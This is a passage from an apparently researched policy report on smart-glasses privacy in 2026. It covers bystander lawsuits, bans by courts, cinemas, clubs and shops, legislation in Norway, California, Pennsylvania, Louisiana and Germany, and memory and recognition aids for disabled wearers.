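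Buyers can also obtain evidence more easily. Levine (2026), in *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit*, describes a case that a Californian owner of the glasses filed in October after finding private conversations in his account's voice log. He says he had not spoken the wake phrase before any of them. He seeks $5,000 for each violation, while Meta says it has resolved the problem. The proposed class covers buyers, although each conversation presumably included at least one other person, who has no log to check.

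A bystander who once sat opposite someone wearing Meta glasses can rarely say what the glasses did, and that lack of evidence could end a case early. In July 2026 a California court dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini assistant because the plaintiffs had alleged only what it could read in their messages, not what it had read. Wen, a lawyer, concludes from the ruling that plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool actually did.

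Bystanders have a stronger argument about consent because they accepted no terms of service, and under California's all-party rule a wearer cannot consent on their behalf to the recording of a confidential conversation. They may also have a claim for intrusion if the glasses filmed them somewhere private. A woman whose partner's glasses filmed her undressing at home therefore has a much stronger case than the man in the station, who was in a public place and may not have said anything confidential.

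No ruling has been reported yet on the bystanders' claims in *Bartone*. If the court allows the claims, notifying bystanders of the case will be awkward for the lawyers, because somebody would have to identify the people in the footage, most obviously by using face recognition.

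## Bans by venues and refusals by shops

The drinkers at Molotov's had little legal recourse against a woman who filmed them with Google Glass, but the bar's owner could have told her to take it off or leave. Owners had this power long before wearable cameras went on sale, and in 2026 many used it against smart glasses.

### The power to refuse entry

A customer enters a pub or theatre with the owner's permission, and the owner can attach conditions to that permission. A customer who breaks a condition and refuses to leave when asked becomes a trespasser. In England, staff may then use reasonable force to remove her, and in most American states she commits an offence by staying. The owner does not have to show that she recorded anyone or that recording would have been illegal.

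Fiddian, Casellas and Smith (2026), of the Australian law firm Clayton Utz, explain in *Widespread Wearables* that employers have similarly broad authority over what people bring onto their premises. They advise any organisation that wants people to take off or hand over their glasses to announce the rule in advance, apply it consistently and without discrimination, allow for prescription lenses, and store the devices securely.

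A venue or shop owner can eject a customer but generally cannot search her without her agreement, keep her glasses or make her delete a video, so she can leave with any footage she has already recorded.

Judges can ban smart glasses without relying on property rights, because they control what happens in their courtrooms and can punish disobedience as contempt. In February 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and several colleagues wore the company's glasses to a trial in Los Angeles over the harm done by social media. The judge ordered them to take the glasses off and threatened to hold in contempt anyone who had recorded. She did not need a rule about smart glasses to do this. Alan Butler, the president of EPIC, expected most judges to react as strongly, according to EPIC's *The Verge* (2026). Several court systems have since written rules about smart glasses.

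### Courts

Philadelphia's courts used to treat smart glasses like phones. The First Judicial District of Pennsylvania's *Cell Phone and Electronic Devices Policy* required visitors to switch off "Meta glasses" and put them away. Since 30 March 2026, the courts have banned all glasses that can record from their buildings, including prescription pairs, unless the wearer has written permission. Phones are still allowed if they are off and out of sight. A court spokesman, Martin O'Rourke, said the ban should prevent people from intimidating witnesses and jurors by threatening to record them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly courts will ban all smart eyeglasses starting next week* (2026). He said the courts treat the glasses differently from phones because the glasses are "difficult to detect in courtrooms".

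The First Judicial District of Pennsylvania's order, *No Smart Glasses*, denies entry to anyone wearing or carrying smart glasses, but threatens contempt and prosecution only for unauthorised recording. O'Rourke, however, told the newspaper that merely trying to bring a pair inside could lead to arrest and a contempt charge.

New York followed on 20 July with a ban that covers more than 1,240 state and local courts, according to CNHI. *Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities* (Barry, 2026) applies the ban to everyone who enters, including lawyers, witnesses and court staff. Visitors must leave their glasses with uniformed officers, and people with prescription smart glasses are asked, on a sign for the door, to bring an ordinary pair. Barry, who runs the courts' administration, cited secret recording, which state law and court rules already prohibited, and did not mention intimidation.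 National Law Review's *AI Glasses Not a Good Look in New York Courthouses* (2026) calls New York the first state to ban the glasses from all its courthouses, although court systems in Hawaii, Wisconsin and North Carolina had adopted bans by March.

Barry defined smart glasses as eyewear or headwear with a camera, microphone, computer or other technology that lets the user record. This definition covers Meta's camera-free glasses and, read literally, some headphones. It does not cover an audio pendant, but recording a hearing with one would still break the older rules.

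In August, courts in England and Wales began confiscating Meta's glasses at the door and returning them when the wearer leaves (The Next Web, *Meta smart glasses banned from courts across England and Wales*). Visitors may keep their smartphones, which can also record (Local Government Lawyer, *Users who bring Meta glasses into courts or tribunals will have them*). Recording in court without permission was already contempt, punishable by up to two years in prison and possibly a fine (Legal Cheek, *Courts ban Meta glasses*, 2026).

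### The cinema rule of 2014

British cinemas had used the same reasoning twelve years earlier. About a week after Glass went on sale in Britain in June 2014, the Cinema Exhibitors' Association, the trade body for most of the country's cinemas, advised its members to keep the device out. Its policy, quoted in Cineuropa's *UK cinemas ban Google Glass*, asked customers not to bring "wearable technology capable of recording images" into an auditorium. Staff should ask anyone wearing such a device to remove it, and could ask them to leave. The association gave both film theft and customers' privacy as reasons, which explains why the rule applied even when no film was playing.

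Phil Clapp, the association's chief executive, said that with Glass devices it was "generally more difficult to detect when they are and are not recording" than with other devices, and called the policy precautionary. Google replied that people wore Glass above the eyes and that its screen lit up in use, which made it "a fairly lousy device for recording things secretly", according to GBH (2014). Its short battery life also made it poor for stealing films.

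The association could only make recommendations, and not all its members followed them exactly. Vue, a large cinema chain, told Fox News that it would ask customers to take Glass off when the lights dimmed. Customers could therefore wear it before then, when privacy was the only reason given for removing it. Vue also promised to review its policy because such devices might one day replace ordinary glasses.

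In January 2014 an American cinema reported a customer for recording a film with Glass, and Department of Homeland Security officials questioned him. The report was wrong, according to Silicon Republic's *UK cinema chains to ban Google Glass use outright*. 9to5Google adds that he was wearing a prescription version, so he had an ordinary reason to keep it on.

On 29 October 2014 the Motion Picture Association of America and the National Association of Theatre Owners added wearables to their joint policy against film theft. The policy (MPAA, 2014) announced "zero-tolerance" for recording devices during films and required wearables to be "turned off and put away at show time". If people refused, managers could ask them to leave, and would alert the police if there were signs of illegal recording. *US theaters advised to ban 'smart' watches and glasses* (2014) noted that cinemas were free to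 ignore the policy. The policy was narrower than the British one, which applied all the time and gave privacy as a reason.

The British rule outlasted Glass. On 20 August 2026 the same association, now called the UK Cinema Association, announced that many operators were introducing policies "to prohibit and/or restrict" camera glasses. Its statement, reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *UK Cinema Association warns against ‘Smart Glasses’ piracy and privacy concerns*, again cites privacy and piracy, and acknowledges that the glasses can help customers with access needs. Constantin (2026), in *Meta smart glasses*, noted that the 2014 rule was still on the association's website, last updated in January 2023, and that Clapp was still in charge.

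This is the clearest case of an institution carrying a rule from the Glass period over to the new devices, and Clapp's reason for it has become stronger because the new devices are harder for cinema staff to spot than Glass was. But the association did not mention the old rule in its statement, and it knew of no outright bans by its members, which represent more than 90 per cent of British operators. If cinemas had been following the 2014 rule, they would not have needed new policies. They probably stopped thinking about it once Google withdrew Glass and few customers wore cameras on their faces. Reuters' *UK cinemas restricting Meta AI and other smart glasses over piracy concerns* (2026) found that the new policies still vary between venues.

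### Examinations, nightclubs and pubs

Examiners worry that candidates will use smart glasses to cheat. A candidate could photograph a question and have an assistant read her the answer or show it in the lens. The College Board has banned students from using smart glasses during the SAT, an American university entrance test, according to a link in *Some Retailers Are Opting Out of Selling Smart Glasses* (Pero, 2026). Casinos had the same worry about Glass. An examination hall is easier to police than a bar because invigilators know who should be there and watch them throughout.

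Nightclubs have written some of the strictest rules to protect privacy. BASEMENT, a techno club in New York, has prohibited photography since it opened in 2019. *More Music Venues Ban Smart Glasses To Protect Fan Privacy* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the club now ejects anyone found with smart glasses, even in a bag, and may ban that person permanently. Radar, a Danish music venue, only asks guests to put the glasses away. Body Movements, a queer festival in London, banned smart glasses in August and declared itself "not a place for surveillance culture". People at such events may have more to lose from being identified than people in a cinema.

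Houghton also reports that venues do not trust the recording light in dark, crowded rooms. Other flashing lights on a dance floor may make it hard to notice, even though it should be easier to see in the dark than in sunshine, where Hamburg's investigators found it nearly invisible.

Other venues allow the glasses but restrict their use. Burning Man, a festival in Nevada, requires wearers to get explicit permission from everyone in the frame before they record. ATG, a British theatre company, prohibits recording and asks people to take the glasses off during shows. Wetherspoon, a chain of about 800 pubs, objected to "surreptitious surveillance" of its staff and customers. Accounts differ on whether it has banned the glasses or only restricted their use.

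Schools have reason to fear cheating and pupils filming each other, and several American school districts barred the glasses in August. That month, the hacker conference DEF CON also banned them to prevent unauthorised recordings, and staff of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) learned that they could not wear the glasses at work because these count as personal body cameras, according to Social Media Today. Constantin argues that all these institutions cannot tell whether the person in front of them is recording. That describes the courts and clubs well but fits ICE less well, since the agency was controlling which cameras its own staff wore.

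Parvez (2026) reported in *Some Places Have Already Banned AI Glasses* that the list of bans was still growing in mid-November. These bans, unlike those of the Glass era, apply to a product that millions of people own.

### Shops that stopped selling the glasses

Some shops have gone further and refused to sell the glasses. Shops had little chance to refuse Glass because Google mostly sold it directly.

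Hans Anders, one of the largest Dutch chains of opticians, stopped selling Meta's Ray-Ban glasses in the Netherlands and Belgium on 2 October 2026. The decision applied immediately in every store and online, according to *Hans Anders halts sales of Meta glasses after privacy controversy* (Neerman, 2026), which also reports that Dutch hospitals and the defence ministry were tightening their rules. The chain cited the public and political debate and questions about the conditions for using the technology. *Hans Anders pulls Meta’s Ray-Ban glasses from Dutch and Belgian stores* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chain will wait until the debate ends before deciding whether to resume sales, and that the online shop Wehkamp has also paused sales.

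In the weeks before, the newspaper AD had described strangers secretly filming people, especially women, in public. The Dutch data protection authority had warned wearers that they generally could not share videos of identifiable people without permission. Reuters' *Hans Anders halts Meta smart glasses sales over privacy concerns* (2026) notes that this permission would be hard to get in a public place. The consumer association Consumentenbond had threatened to sue Meta and had shown that a sticker could hide the recording light from people in front while letting in light from the side, which defeated Meta's latest safeguard. Meta answered that its glasses "continue to be very popular".

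In Australia, the discount chain Kmart released its Anko camera glasses on 28 July for 89 Australian dollars (about 60 US dollars). The glasses had no recording light and sold out nationally in under a week. Kmart stopped selling them online in October, on the day the privacy regulator announced an investigation into the Chinese company behind their phone app, HeyCyan. Information Age's *Kmart pulls smart glasses from site amid privacy investigation* (2026) reports that the regulator had urged "responsible retailers" to consider whether to keep selling glasses that use the app.

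Information Age found that other Australian shops were still selling camera glasses, with one pair at Big W, another discount chain, and more than a dozen styles at the online shop Kogan. A day later Kelly (2026), in *Kmart pulls smart glasses as privacy probe deepens*, searched Big W's online marketplace and concluded that it had stopped selling them. Amazon still sold many, and Meta still sold its own.

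These refusals are recent and may be temporary. Both chains acted when a regulator was already involved, so they may have feared legal trouble at least as much as they disliked the product. Hans Anders stopped selling the glasses in only two countries. Its parent company runs 776 stores in five countries, but had never sold the glasses in the other three.

In the United States, by contrast, the Ray-Ban Meta frames were among the fastest to sell out in July at National Vision, an optical company with about 1,270 shops, according to Modern Retail's *Meta’s AI glasses are already among the fastest sellers at America’s Best* (2026). MediaPost reported that the electronics chain Best Buy was opening Meta Lab areas in 50 stores. A Dutch customer whom Hans Anders turns away can still buy the glasses elsewhere, and pairs already sold still work.

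### Whether staff can enforce a ban

Bar staff could recognise Glass from across the room, but busy staff have to look closely at a pair of Ray-Ban smart glasses to find the camera. Shops have the same difficulty. Retailers have dealt for years with customers who film pranks and confrontations on the shop floor, and Retail Gazette's *Should retailers ban smart glasses from their stores?* (2026) notes that the glasses make such filming considerably harder to spot.

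Mistakes are likely because so many people wear ordinary glasses. Suppose 150 people with glasses visit a pub one evening, and three of them have smart glasses. The staff spot two of the three, but also mistake one in twenty ordinary pairs for smart ones. They would challenge about nine people, about seven of whom would be wearing ordinary glasses. Most would only be annoyed, but federal officials questioned the American cinema-goer in 2014.

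Courts can enforce a ban better because guards at their entrances already check bags, but the Philadelphia Inquirer could not establish whether the courts would add screening to find the glasses. Few pubs could practically examine every customer's frames, and customers might object to that more than to the cameras.

Prescription lenses make enforcement harder still. Somebody who needs her glasses to see cannot put them away for a two-hour film. New York's courts ask people to bring another pair, which is reasonable for a hearing scheduled weeks ahead, but few people would carry a spare in case they stop at a pub on the way home. The venue must then either turn such customers away or let them keep their glasses on and trust them not to record. Customers who rely on the glasses because of a disability have a stronger claim to an exception.

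Defenders of bans can reply that a rule does not need perfect detection to be useful. Cinemas rarely search bags for outside food, but most people know the rule, and staff can point to it when they see someone eating. Similarly, if a venue posts a ban on the glasses, a wearer cannot plausibly claim she thought they were allowed, and the manager can ask her to leave without proving that she was filming. Other customers can also report wearers the staff have missed. Celluloid Junkie's *New MPAA and NATO Wearables Policy Is As Much About Social Norms* (2014) argued that the American cinema policy was as much about acceptable behaviour as about piracy.

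A sign would also help people like the café customers in Seattle who felt helpless to enforce their wishes, because they would not have to confront the wearer themselves.

Nobody seems to have measured how many wearers comply with these bans, and those who do are probably the least dangerous. Someone who wears the glasses to remember conversations has little reason to defy a sign, but a man who secretly films women already knows they would object. If he is willing to put a sticker over the recording light, he will probably ignore the sign too. Bans may therefore do more to restrict the use of glasses as memory aids than to stop the covert filming that prompted them.

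### Recognition without a recording

Many venues prohibit recording, but face recognition can work without it. Suppose the woman from the station goes to Burning Man with glasses that compare each face with her gallery, quietly play a matching name and delete the picture at once. She has recorded nobody, so the festival's rule, read in its ordinary sense, does not require her to ask anyone's permission, even though the people around her may mind being identified more than being photographed.

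A ban on the device avoids the problem because it applies whatever the software does. Philadelphia's order and the British cinema rule both cover devices that can record, even if the wearer never records. Continuous capture could still lead to disputes over the wording. Meta reportedly planned not to give wearers of its super-sensing prototype access to the raw footage, so a wearer might claim that the glasses did not let her record. A guard would be unlikely to accept this, but a venue could avoid the dispute by banning wearable cameras and microphones whether or not they store what they capture.

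Few venues seem to have considered face recognition separately from cameras, and some owners may not want to. Banning customers' cameras protects customers from each other, but the owner can still use its own cameras to identify them. In 2022 the company that runs Madison Square Garden in New York used face recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it.

### Streets, beaches and trains

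Bars and theatres can make rules only for their own premises. BASEMENT's ban stops protecting a clubber when she leaves, and much of the filming of women that caused the outcry in 2026 happened in the street or near beaches. A city can also make rules for the places it runs, and Brisbane's public pools have banned secret filming with smart glasses. Restricting what people wear in the street would require legislation.

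Public transport is a harder case. Trains and stations have owners, so a railway company could make it a condition of travel that passengers take off smart glasses. But it would have to enforce this at hundreds of stations, many without staff, against passengers who may need their glasses to read the departure board. Bystanders also have less choice there, since the man who met the woman in the station had to catch his train, whereas a drinker who dislikes one pub's policy can go to another.

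## Regulators and legislatures in 2026

Only public authorities can ban smart glasses from beaches and parks, and in 2026 several began trying to. Some want to ban the glasses from particular places. Others want to set rules for how they are designed or used, or to ban their sale. Most of these measures are still proposals.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
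| Norway's temporary ban in certain places | Wearers | Government announced it in October; parliament must agree |
| California's SB 1130 | Makers, sellers and wearers | Governor vetoed it on 30 September |
| Pennsylvania's bill on recording signals and identification | Mainly makers and sellers | House committee approved it in October |
| Louisiana's HB 410 | Wearers | In force since 1 August |
| Germany's rule on disguised recording devices | Makers, sellers and owners | In force; campaigners want prosecutors to apply it to Meta's glasses |
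| Australia's investigation of the HeyCyan app | The app's provider | Began in October |

### Bans in public places

Norway's government said in early October that it would ask parliament for a temporary ban on smart glasses "as soon as possible". According to ABC News' *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026), the ban could apply in healthcare facilities and in fitness centres with changing rooms and showers. The government is particularly concerned about places where children gather, such as schools, kindergartens, playgrounds and youth clubs. The ban may also include concerts, sports events, parks, beaches, museums and shopping centres. People could still use the glasses privately and in some other places, and vulnerable groups might get exceptions.

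Torgeir Micaelsen, the minister responsible for digital policy, wants the ban to allow time for an "informed debate" about permanent rules. An expert group will advise on the rules, according to Telecompaper's *Norwegian govt plans interim ban on AI glasses in certain public places*.

CTV News' *Norway to crack down on use of smart glasses* reports that in August his predecessor, Karianne Tung, was considering a ban on features such as recognising other people's faces in public spaces. This would have protected people in the street from face recognition but let wearers keep filming. The October plan would stop both filming and face recognition, but only in the listed places, and the reported list does not include railway stations.

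A Hamburg initiative covers public transport and swimming pools. The city owns the companies that run most of its pools and its underground trains, so it could do much through conditions of entry and travel, without a new law.

The main advantage of banning the glasses from a place is that nobody has to prove what the wearer was doing with them. A parent at a playground does not have to notice a light or know whether the software recognises faces. But the ban also stops a wearer from translating a sign or listening to directions, while the person beside her can film with a phone. That loss seems small in a changing room, where hardly anyone has a good reason to wear a camera. The ban is harder to justify on a beach, where families film each other all day. The best argument for a beach ban is that people can usually see when someone holds up a phone to film. That supports banning hidden cameras,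 but not every pair of glasses with a microphone.

### California's attempt to regulate design

California came closest to regulating the glasses themselves. State senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced SB 1130 in February 2026 to punish secret recording in private parts of shops and offices, and to stop the trade in products that disable recording lights. *SB 1130 (Reyes)* (2026), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that she later added a duty on makers at the request of an Assembly committee.

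GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026) reproduces the final text of the California bill, which would have banned making or selling wearable recording devices in the state from 2028 unless they had a light, sound or other signal prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby. The bill would also have banned selling, buying or using products mainly meant to disable the signal. Wearers would have needed explicit consent to record people in any part of a shop or office where those people reasonably expected privacy, and could have been jailed for up to a year for recording without it.

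These duties depended on whether the device was "capturing" somebody. The bill defined capturing as storing sound or video of another person or sending it to someone else, and excluded temporary processing. Glasses that compared a face with a gallery on the wearer's phone and immediately deleted the picture would not have captured anyone. The bill would have let them identify a patient in a doctor's examination room without showing a light or obtaining consent.

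The bill would have been harder to apply to continuous capture. Its definition covered sound and video but did not mention photographs, which appeared separately in a clause about filming the police. A company could have argued that a still picture every few seconds was not video. Meta's super-sensing prototype reportedly also collects audio, which the bill would have covered if the glasses stored it or sent it to a company.

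Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, supported the bill but acknowledged that it did not deal with face recognition. The group urged the committee to consider further legislation against what it called a "grave threat".

The Assembly passed the final version by 57 votes to 14, after less than a minute on the floor (CalMatters, *SB 1130*, 2026), and the Senate passed it by 29 to 10. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. In his message, quoted in *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026), he accepted that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response". But he thought the definition of a wearable recording device was so broad that it could include smartwatches and cause "significant confusion and unintended consequences". He also noted that California already prohibits recording people without consent in private spaces (Austin, *Newsom vetoes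 measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*, 2026).

Both votes exceeded the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but California's legislators have not overridden one in more than forty years. Their two-year session ended on 30 November, so the bill has lapsed. Any new bill would probably go to Newsom's successor, who takes office in January.

Newsom was right about the wording. The bill would have covered a watch with a microphone, because it is designed to be worn and can record sound. Legislators had already narrowed the definition, which at first included anything that could be worn. The final version exempted ordinary wireless headphones and the headsets that employers give their staff. Legislators could have exempted watches too, but it is not clear that they should have. A watch that records a conversation gives the other person no more warning than glasses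 do, and a rule limited to glasses would miss audio pendants.

A narrower bill might not have satisfied him. In 2022 he vetoed a bill on smart speaker recordings, arguing that it could confuse consumers and have unintended consequences, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1130 (Reyes)* (2026).

Business groups led by TechNet, whose members include Meta and Google, also objected to the bill, which they thought was too unclear for a criminal law. They asked what would happen if a patient in a waiting room recorded a card game with a relative and another patient appeared in the background. The bill didn't specify whether people can expect privacy there.

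The design duty was vague too. Hamburg's data protection authority and Germany's Federal Network Agency have examined recording lights on smart glasses and disagree about whether bystanders can see them, so a court could hardly have known what would alert "a reasonable person in the vicinity". A workable rule would have to specify the signal's brightness and the distance and angle from which people must be able to see it. Regulators don't yet have good evidence for choosing these figures. CNIL notes that some authorities have questioned the lights because nobody has tested them comprehensively in the field.

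### Other American bills

Pennsylvania's bill deals most directly with face recognition. Joe Ciresi, who chairs the state House's technology committee, introduced HB 2603 in June to require a visible recording signal on all smart glasses made, sold or used in the state (the Pennsylvania House's *Ciresi introduces bill requiring smart glasses to have visible indicator when recording*). In October, Sataua reports, a House committee approved a bill, apparently the same one, that would also prohibit the glasses from using biometric data to identify anyone other than the user. Read literally, this would stop the woman in the station from using her glasses to recognise even a friend who had agreed to be in her gallery, unless the bill makes an exception for consent. Pennsylvania's legislative session ended on 30 November, so if both chambers had not passed the bill by then, its supporters will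 have to reintroduce it.

Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, describes a revived US bill that would stop federal agencies from using biometric surveillance unless Congress had explicitly authorised it. The bill might affect a federal agent wearing face-recognition glasses, but not a private wearer.

Since 1 August, Louisiana law has required wearers of smart glasses who record or transcribe a direct conversation to tell the others in it. Under this law, the woman in the station would have had to tell the man before recording what he said about his mother.

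But the Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 410* has wide exceptions. It exempts recordings wearers make in their own home, workplace or vehicle, and recordings that preserve evidence of a crime. It also exempts conversations the wearer is not part of, presumably because the state's wiretapping law already covers those. According to a digest by the Louisiana Legislature (2026), the law does not apply to people the glasses capture incidentally in public, and anyone who sues must prove actual damages.

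The man in the station would probably have none. If the glasses had only told the woman his name, she would have had no duty to tell him anything, because the law covers recording and transcribing.

### Stopping sales

German law prohibits making, importing, selling or owning devices that are disguised as ordinary objects and are particularly suited to, and intended for, recording people without their noticing. HateAid relied on this rule in the criminal complaint it filed in August over the sale of Meta's glasses.

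The best-known use of the rule was against My Friend Cayla, a doll that answered children's questions by sending their speech over the internet through a phone app. The Federal Network Agency banned the doll in February 2017 because anyone nearby could connect to it by Bluetooth and listen to the child. The agency told parents to destroy their dolls but did not plan to take action against the parents. It did not have to show that anyone had spied on a child.

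The Cayla doll is a much closer precedent for a German sales ban than Glass, which did not look like ordinary spectacles. But the agency that banned Cayla has not banned Meta's glasses, because it trusts the recording light more than Hamburg's authority does. It would find it harder to allow glasses without a light, such as the pair Kmart sold in Australia, or glasses that recorded all day with the light off, which Meta has reportedly considered.

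A sales ban protects bystanders before anyone has recorded them, and officials only have to monitor shops and importers. It also takes the glasses away from everyone who uses them harmlessly. Because the German rule covers ownership, people who had bought the glasses in good faith would in principle have to give them up.

A ban on products that disable the recording light would be much narrower. One seller offered to disable the light on Meta's glasses for $60, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee. Even the business groups that opposed SB 1130 accepted that people who make, sell or use such products should be liable if they know what the products are for. This measure has the broadest support, but it would achieve less than its supporters hope because officials can stop a company from selling a device that hides the light but can't stop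 the sale of stickers and tape.

European countries have limited freedom to regulate the sale and design of wearables on their own. If a radio device meets the EU's requirements, a member state generally has to allow it on the market. Since August 2025 these requirements have included privacy safeguards for wearables, but they protect the device's user and subscriber, not the people around them. A requirement to design devices in a way that protects bystanders would probably have to come from the EU as a whole. Five EU states have called for a common approach to smart glasses.

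### Investigations and joint positions

Australia's privacy regulator is investigating the company behind the phone app for Kmart's camera glasses. The regulator has little power over wearers, because the Privacy Act mainly governs businesses and public agencies and does not apply to people acting in a personal capacity. But since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue anyone, including a wearer, for a serious invasion of privacy.

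The same regulator had ruled against Kmart in September 2025 for using face recognition in 28 shops to detect refund fraud. The regulator considered it disproportionate to scan large numbers of customers to find a few dishonest ones. A company that scanned everyone in a station to help a wearer find her friends would face the same objection, and would have a less serious purpose to justify the scanning.

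*Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (Dent, 2026) reports that US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey have asked Meta how it is dealing with "serious" privacy risks. They want to know whether the company examined the glasses' effects on human rights and tested them for safety. They asked for an answer before Thanksgiving (26 November), according to Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026), which quotes a Gizmodo story. In 2013 data protection authorities asked Google a similar question about Glass, and Google did not send them a risk assessment. The senators' letter does not oblige Meta to send one either.

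The G7 compendium that CNIL prepared in June 2026 collects the authorities' existing positions and creates no new duties. CNIL asks wearers of smart glasses to tell people nearby when the glasses are active, and to switch them off where phones are prohibited. Canada's authority encourages people to choose devices with a mute button or a camera cover. The EDPS tells legislatures that police should use face recognition in public only under a specific law.

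According to the compendium, Japanese courts tend to reject complaints about fixed security cameras unless somebody installed them to follow a particular person. The compendium suggests that glasses with face recognition and location data could let a wearer track someone from place to place, which would make a claim for damages or an injunction more likely to succeed. On this reasoning, the harm lies in linking sightings of a person, whereas most of the new bills focus on recording.

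### New rules or existing law

Opponents of new rules argue that the law already punishes the worst behaviour. Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, published by a Washington think tank, calls demands for special rules premature. Every American state has a law on recording conversations, and somebody with a phone can stream video all day without a warning light. Ambrose would prefer a general federal privacy law and action against products that block the glasses' warning light, and compares these products to the number-plate covers drivers use to avoid tolls.

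The strength of this argument is its focus on what people do, whichever device they use. A man who films in a changing room deserves the same punishment whether he uses glasses or a phone. But most states let wearers record their own conversations without telling anyone, and Congress has debated a general privacy law for years without passing one.

Existing law may also have gaps in private places. California makes it a crime to film people undressing with a "concealed" camera, and Consumer Reports argued that glasses worn on the face may not count as concealed. It mentioned a woman who noticed during a waxing appointment that the beautician was wearing Meta glasses. The beautician said they were not recording, but the customer could not check. The gap may be small, because another part of the same law covers anyone who uses a device to look into a private room with intent to invade somebody's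 privacy. Under SB 1130, though, a prosecutor would only have had to show that the customer had not consented, which is easier than proving intent. A prominent signal might also have shown her whether the glasses were recording.

For glasses that record on command, a better recording light and a rule against tampering with it would place very little burden on wearers. Bans make most sense in places where people undress, receive medical care or look after children. These measures would do little to protect the man in the station if the woman used her glasses only to learn his name.

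A limit on what makers may build into the glasses, like the one in Pennsylvania's bill, would help bystanders more. It would apply to only a few companies, and outsiders could check compliance by examining the companies' apps, as Buchodi examined Meta's. Wearers could still send footage to a face search engine, as the Harvard students did, so legislators would have to regulate those services as well. The limit would also take away a function that some wearers badly need, unless it allowed them to recognise people who had agreed to be recognised.

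### Whether Glass led to these rules

The second step of the argument from Glass is that public rejection, working through venues and officials, stopped or reshaped the product. Officials did not stop Glass, though their letters may have helped keep face recognition off it. Their 2026 documents hardly mention the episode, which suggests that it did not teach them how to regulate later devices.

California's legislative staff cited recent events to explain the need for SB 1130. The Senate privacy committee's analysis begins with the seven million pairs of smart glasses sold in 2025 and Meta's reported plans for face recognition. The Assembly committee's analysis cites men who film their attempts to pick up women, and includes complaints about Meta's contractors in Kenya and about customers secretly recording restaurant workers. Neither analysis mentions Glass. The Senate Committee on Public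 Safety's *SB 1130* (2026) acknowledges that smart glasses have existed for years, but dates their popularity to Meta's first pair in 2021. The G7 compendium refers to "highly publicised early prototypes" of the 2010s and names Google Glass only in a footnote, in the title of a medical paper.

The timing also suggests that Glass was not the cause. Meta had sold camera glasses for more than four years before Reyes introduced her bill. By then sales were far higher, and women were finding videos of themselves online. Both developments were new, but it is hard to say which moved legislators, because more wearers tend to produce more incidents. In 2014 Google could tell state legislators that regulation was premature because so few people had Glass, an argument Meta can no longer make.

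Glass probably had some indirect influence. The compendium relies heavily on a 2014 opinion by Europe's data protection authorities and a 2015 paper by an international working group, both written when Glass was still a recent controversy. It repeats their concern that glasses lack the usual signs of recording, such as a raised phone. EPIC had made the same point about Glass in 2013. Senator Markey is a more personal link. He co-chaired the House privacy caucus before moving to the Senate in 2013, and its members wrote to Google about Glass that May.

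Legislators could still learn from how the Glass-era driving bills were drafted. Gershowitz found them weak because an outsider could not easily tell whether a driver was "using" Glass. SB 1130's consent rule had the same problem, since it depended on whether the glasses were capturing anyone, which is just as hard to see. Norway could repeat the mistake if its ban covers the "use" of smart glasses without saying whether that includes wearing them switched off.

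## Memory aids and exceptions for disabled wearers

A playground ban on smart glasses also applies to a mother who needs them to recognise her own children. Norway's government has said vulnerable groups might get exceptions from its ban, and the California bill that Newsom vetoed contained an exception. Disabled wearers have the strongest case for glasses that name people or recall conversations, because the glasses would give them an ability most people already have.

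### What the glasses could do for disabled people

People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can see faces clearly but cannot recognise them. Some acquire it through a stroke or head injury, and others have it all their lives. Many estimates put it at around two per cent of the population, depending on the definition. People with severe cases may walk past their own spouses in the street. They rely on voices, hairstyles, clothes and familiar settings, so they may not know a colleague who turns up at the supermarket with a new haircut. They mostly need names for people they already know, and a wearable device would need only a small gallery of those people's faces to provide them.

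A person with dementia may need glasses that do more than name her visitor, because she may also forget what he said an hour ago and whether she has eaten. Even healthy older people forget the details of single events. *Developing a Protocol Using Wearable Cameras for Memory Training With Older Adults* gives the example of someone who thinks she took her medicine today when she took it yesterday. Glasses could help with such lapses only if they had stored some record of the day, including what other people said.

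Blind people often recognize their friends by voice, but only once the friends speak. Glasses with face recognition could tell a blind wearer who is in the room before anyone speaks. Glasses can also read signs and describe surroundings, which involves filming bystanders but not computing templates of their faces. In July 2026, Meta donated 15,000 pairs of glasses to visually impaired adults in Ireland, PPC Land reports.

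Small companies have sold face recognition to blind people for years. OrCam, an Israeli firm, made a camera that clips to ordinary glasses and speaks the names of people the wearer has enrolled. Envision, a Dutch firm, built a similar function into glasses based on Google's business edition of Glass. A version of Glass did therefore eventually name people, but only for a few wearers and only from faces they had enrolled themselves.

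### Trials of memory and recognition aids

The best-known evidence that a wearable camera can help memory comes from one patient with amnesia, known as Mrs B. *Lifelog Retrieval From Daily Digital Data* describes a case study in which SenseCam improved her short-term and long-term recall, while a written diary helped only in the short term. She recalled about 80 per cent of recent events after looking through the pictures, and about 49 per cent with the diary. A single case is enough to justify testing the method further, but it doesn't show how many other patients would benefit.

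A camera has an advantage over a diary for someone with a poor memory. *Cognitive Intervention Targeting Autobiographical Memory Impairment in Patients With Schizophrenia* notes that a diary contains only what the patient remembered and that rereading it can reinforce false memories. This weakens the objection that a wearer could write a note after each conversation instead. However, the same article describes two studies in which diaries helped people with schizophrenia remember events more specifically, in one of them for up to three months.

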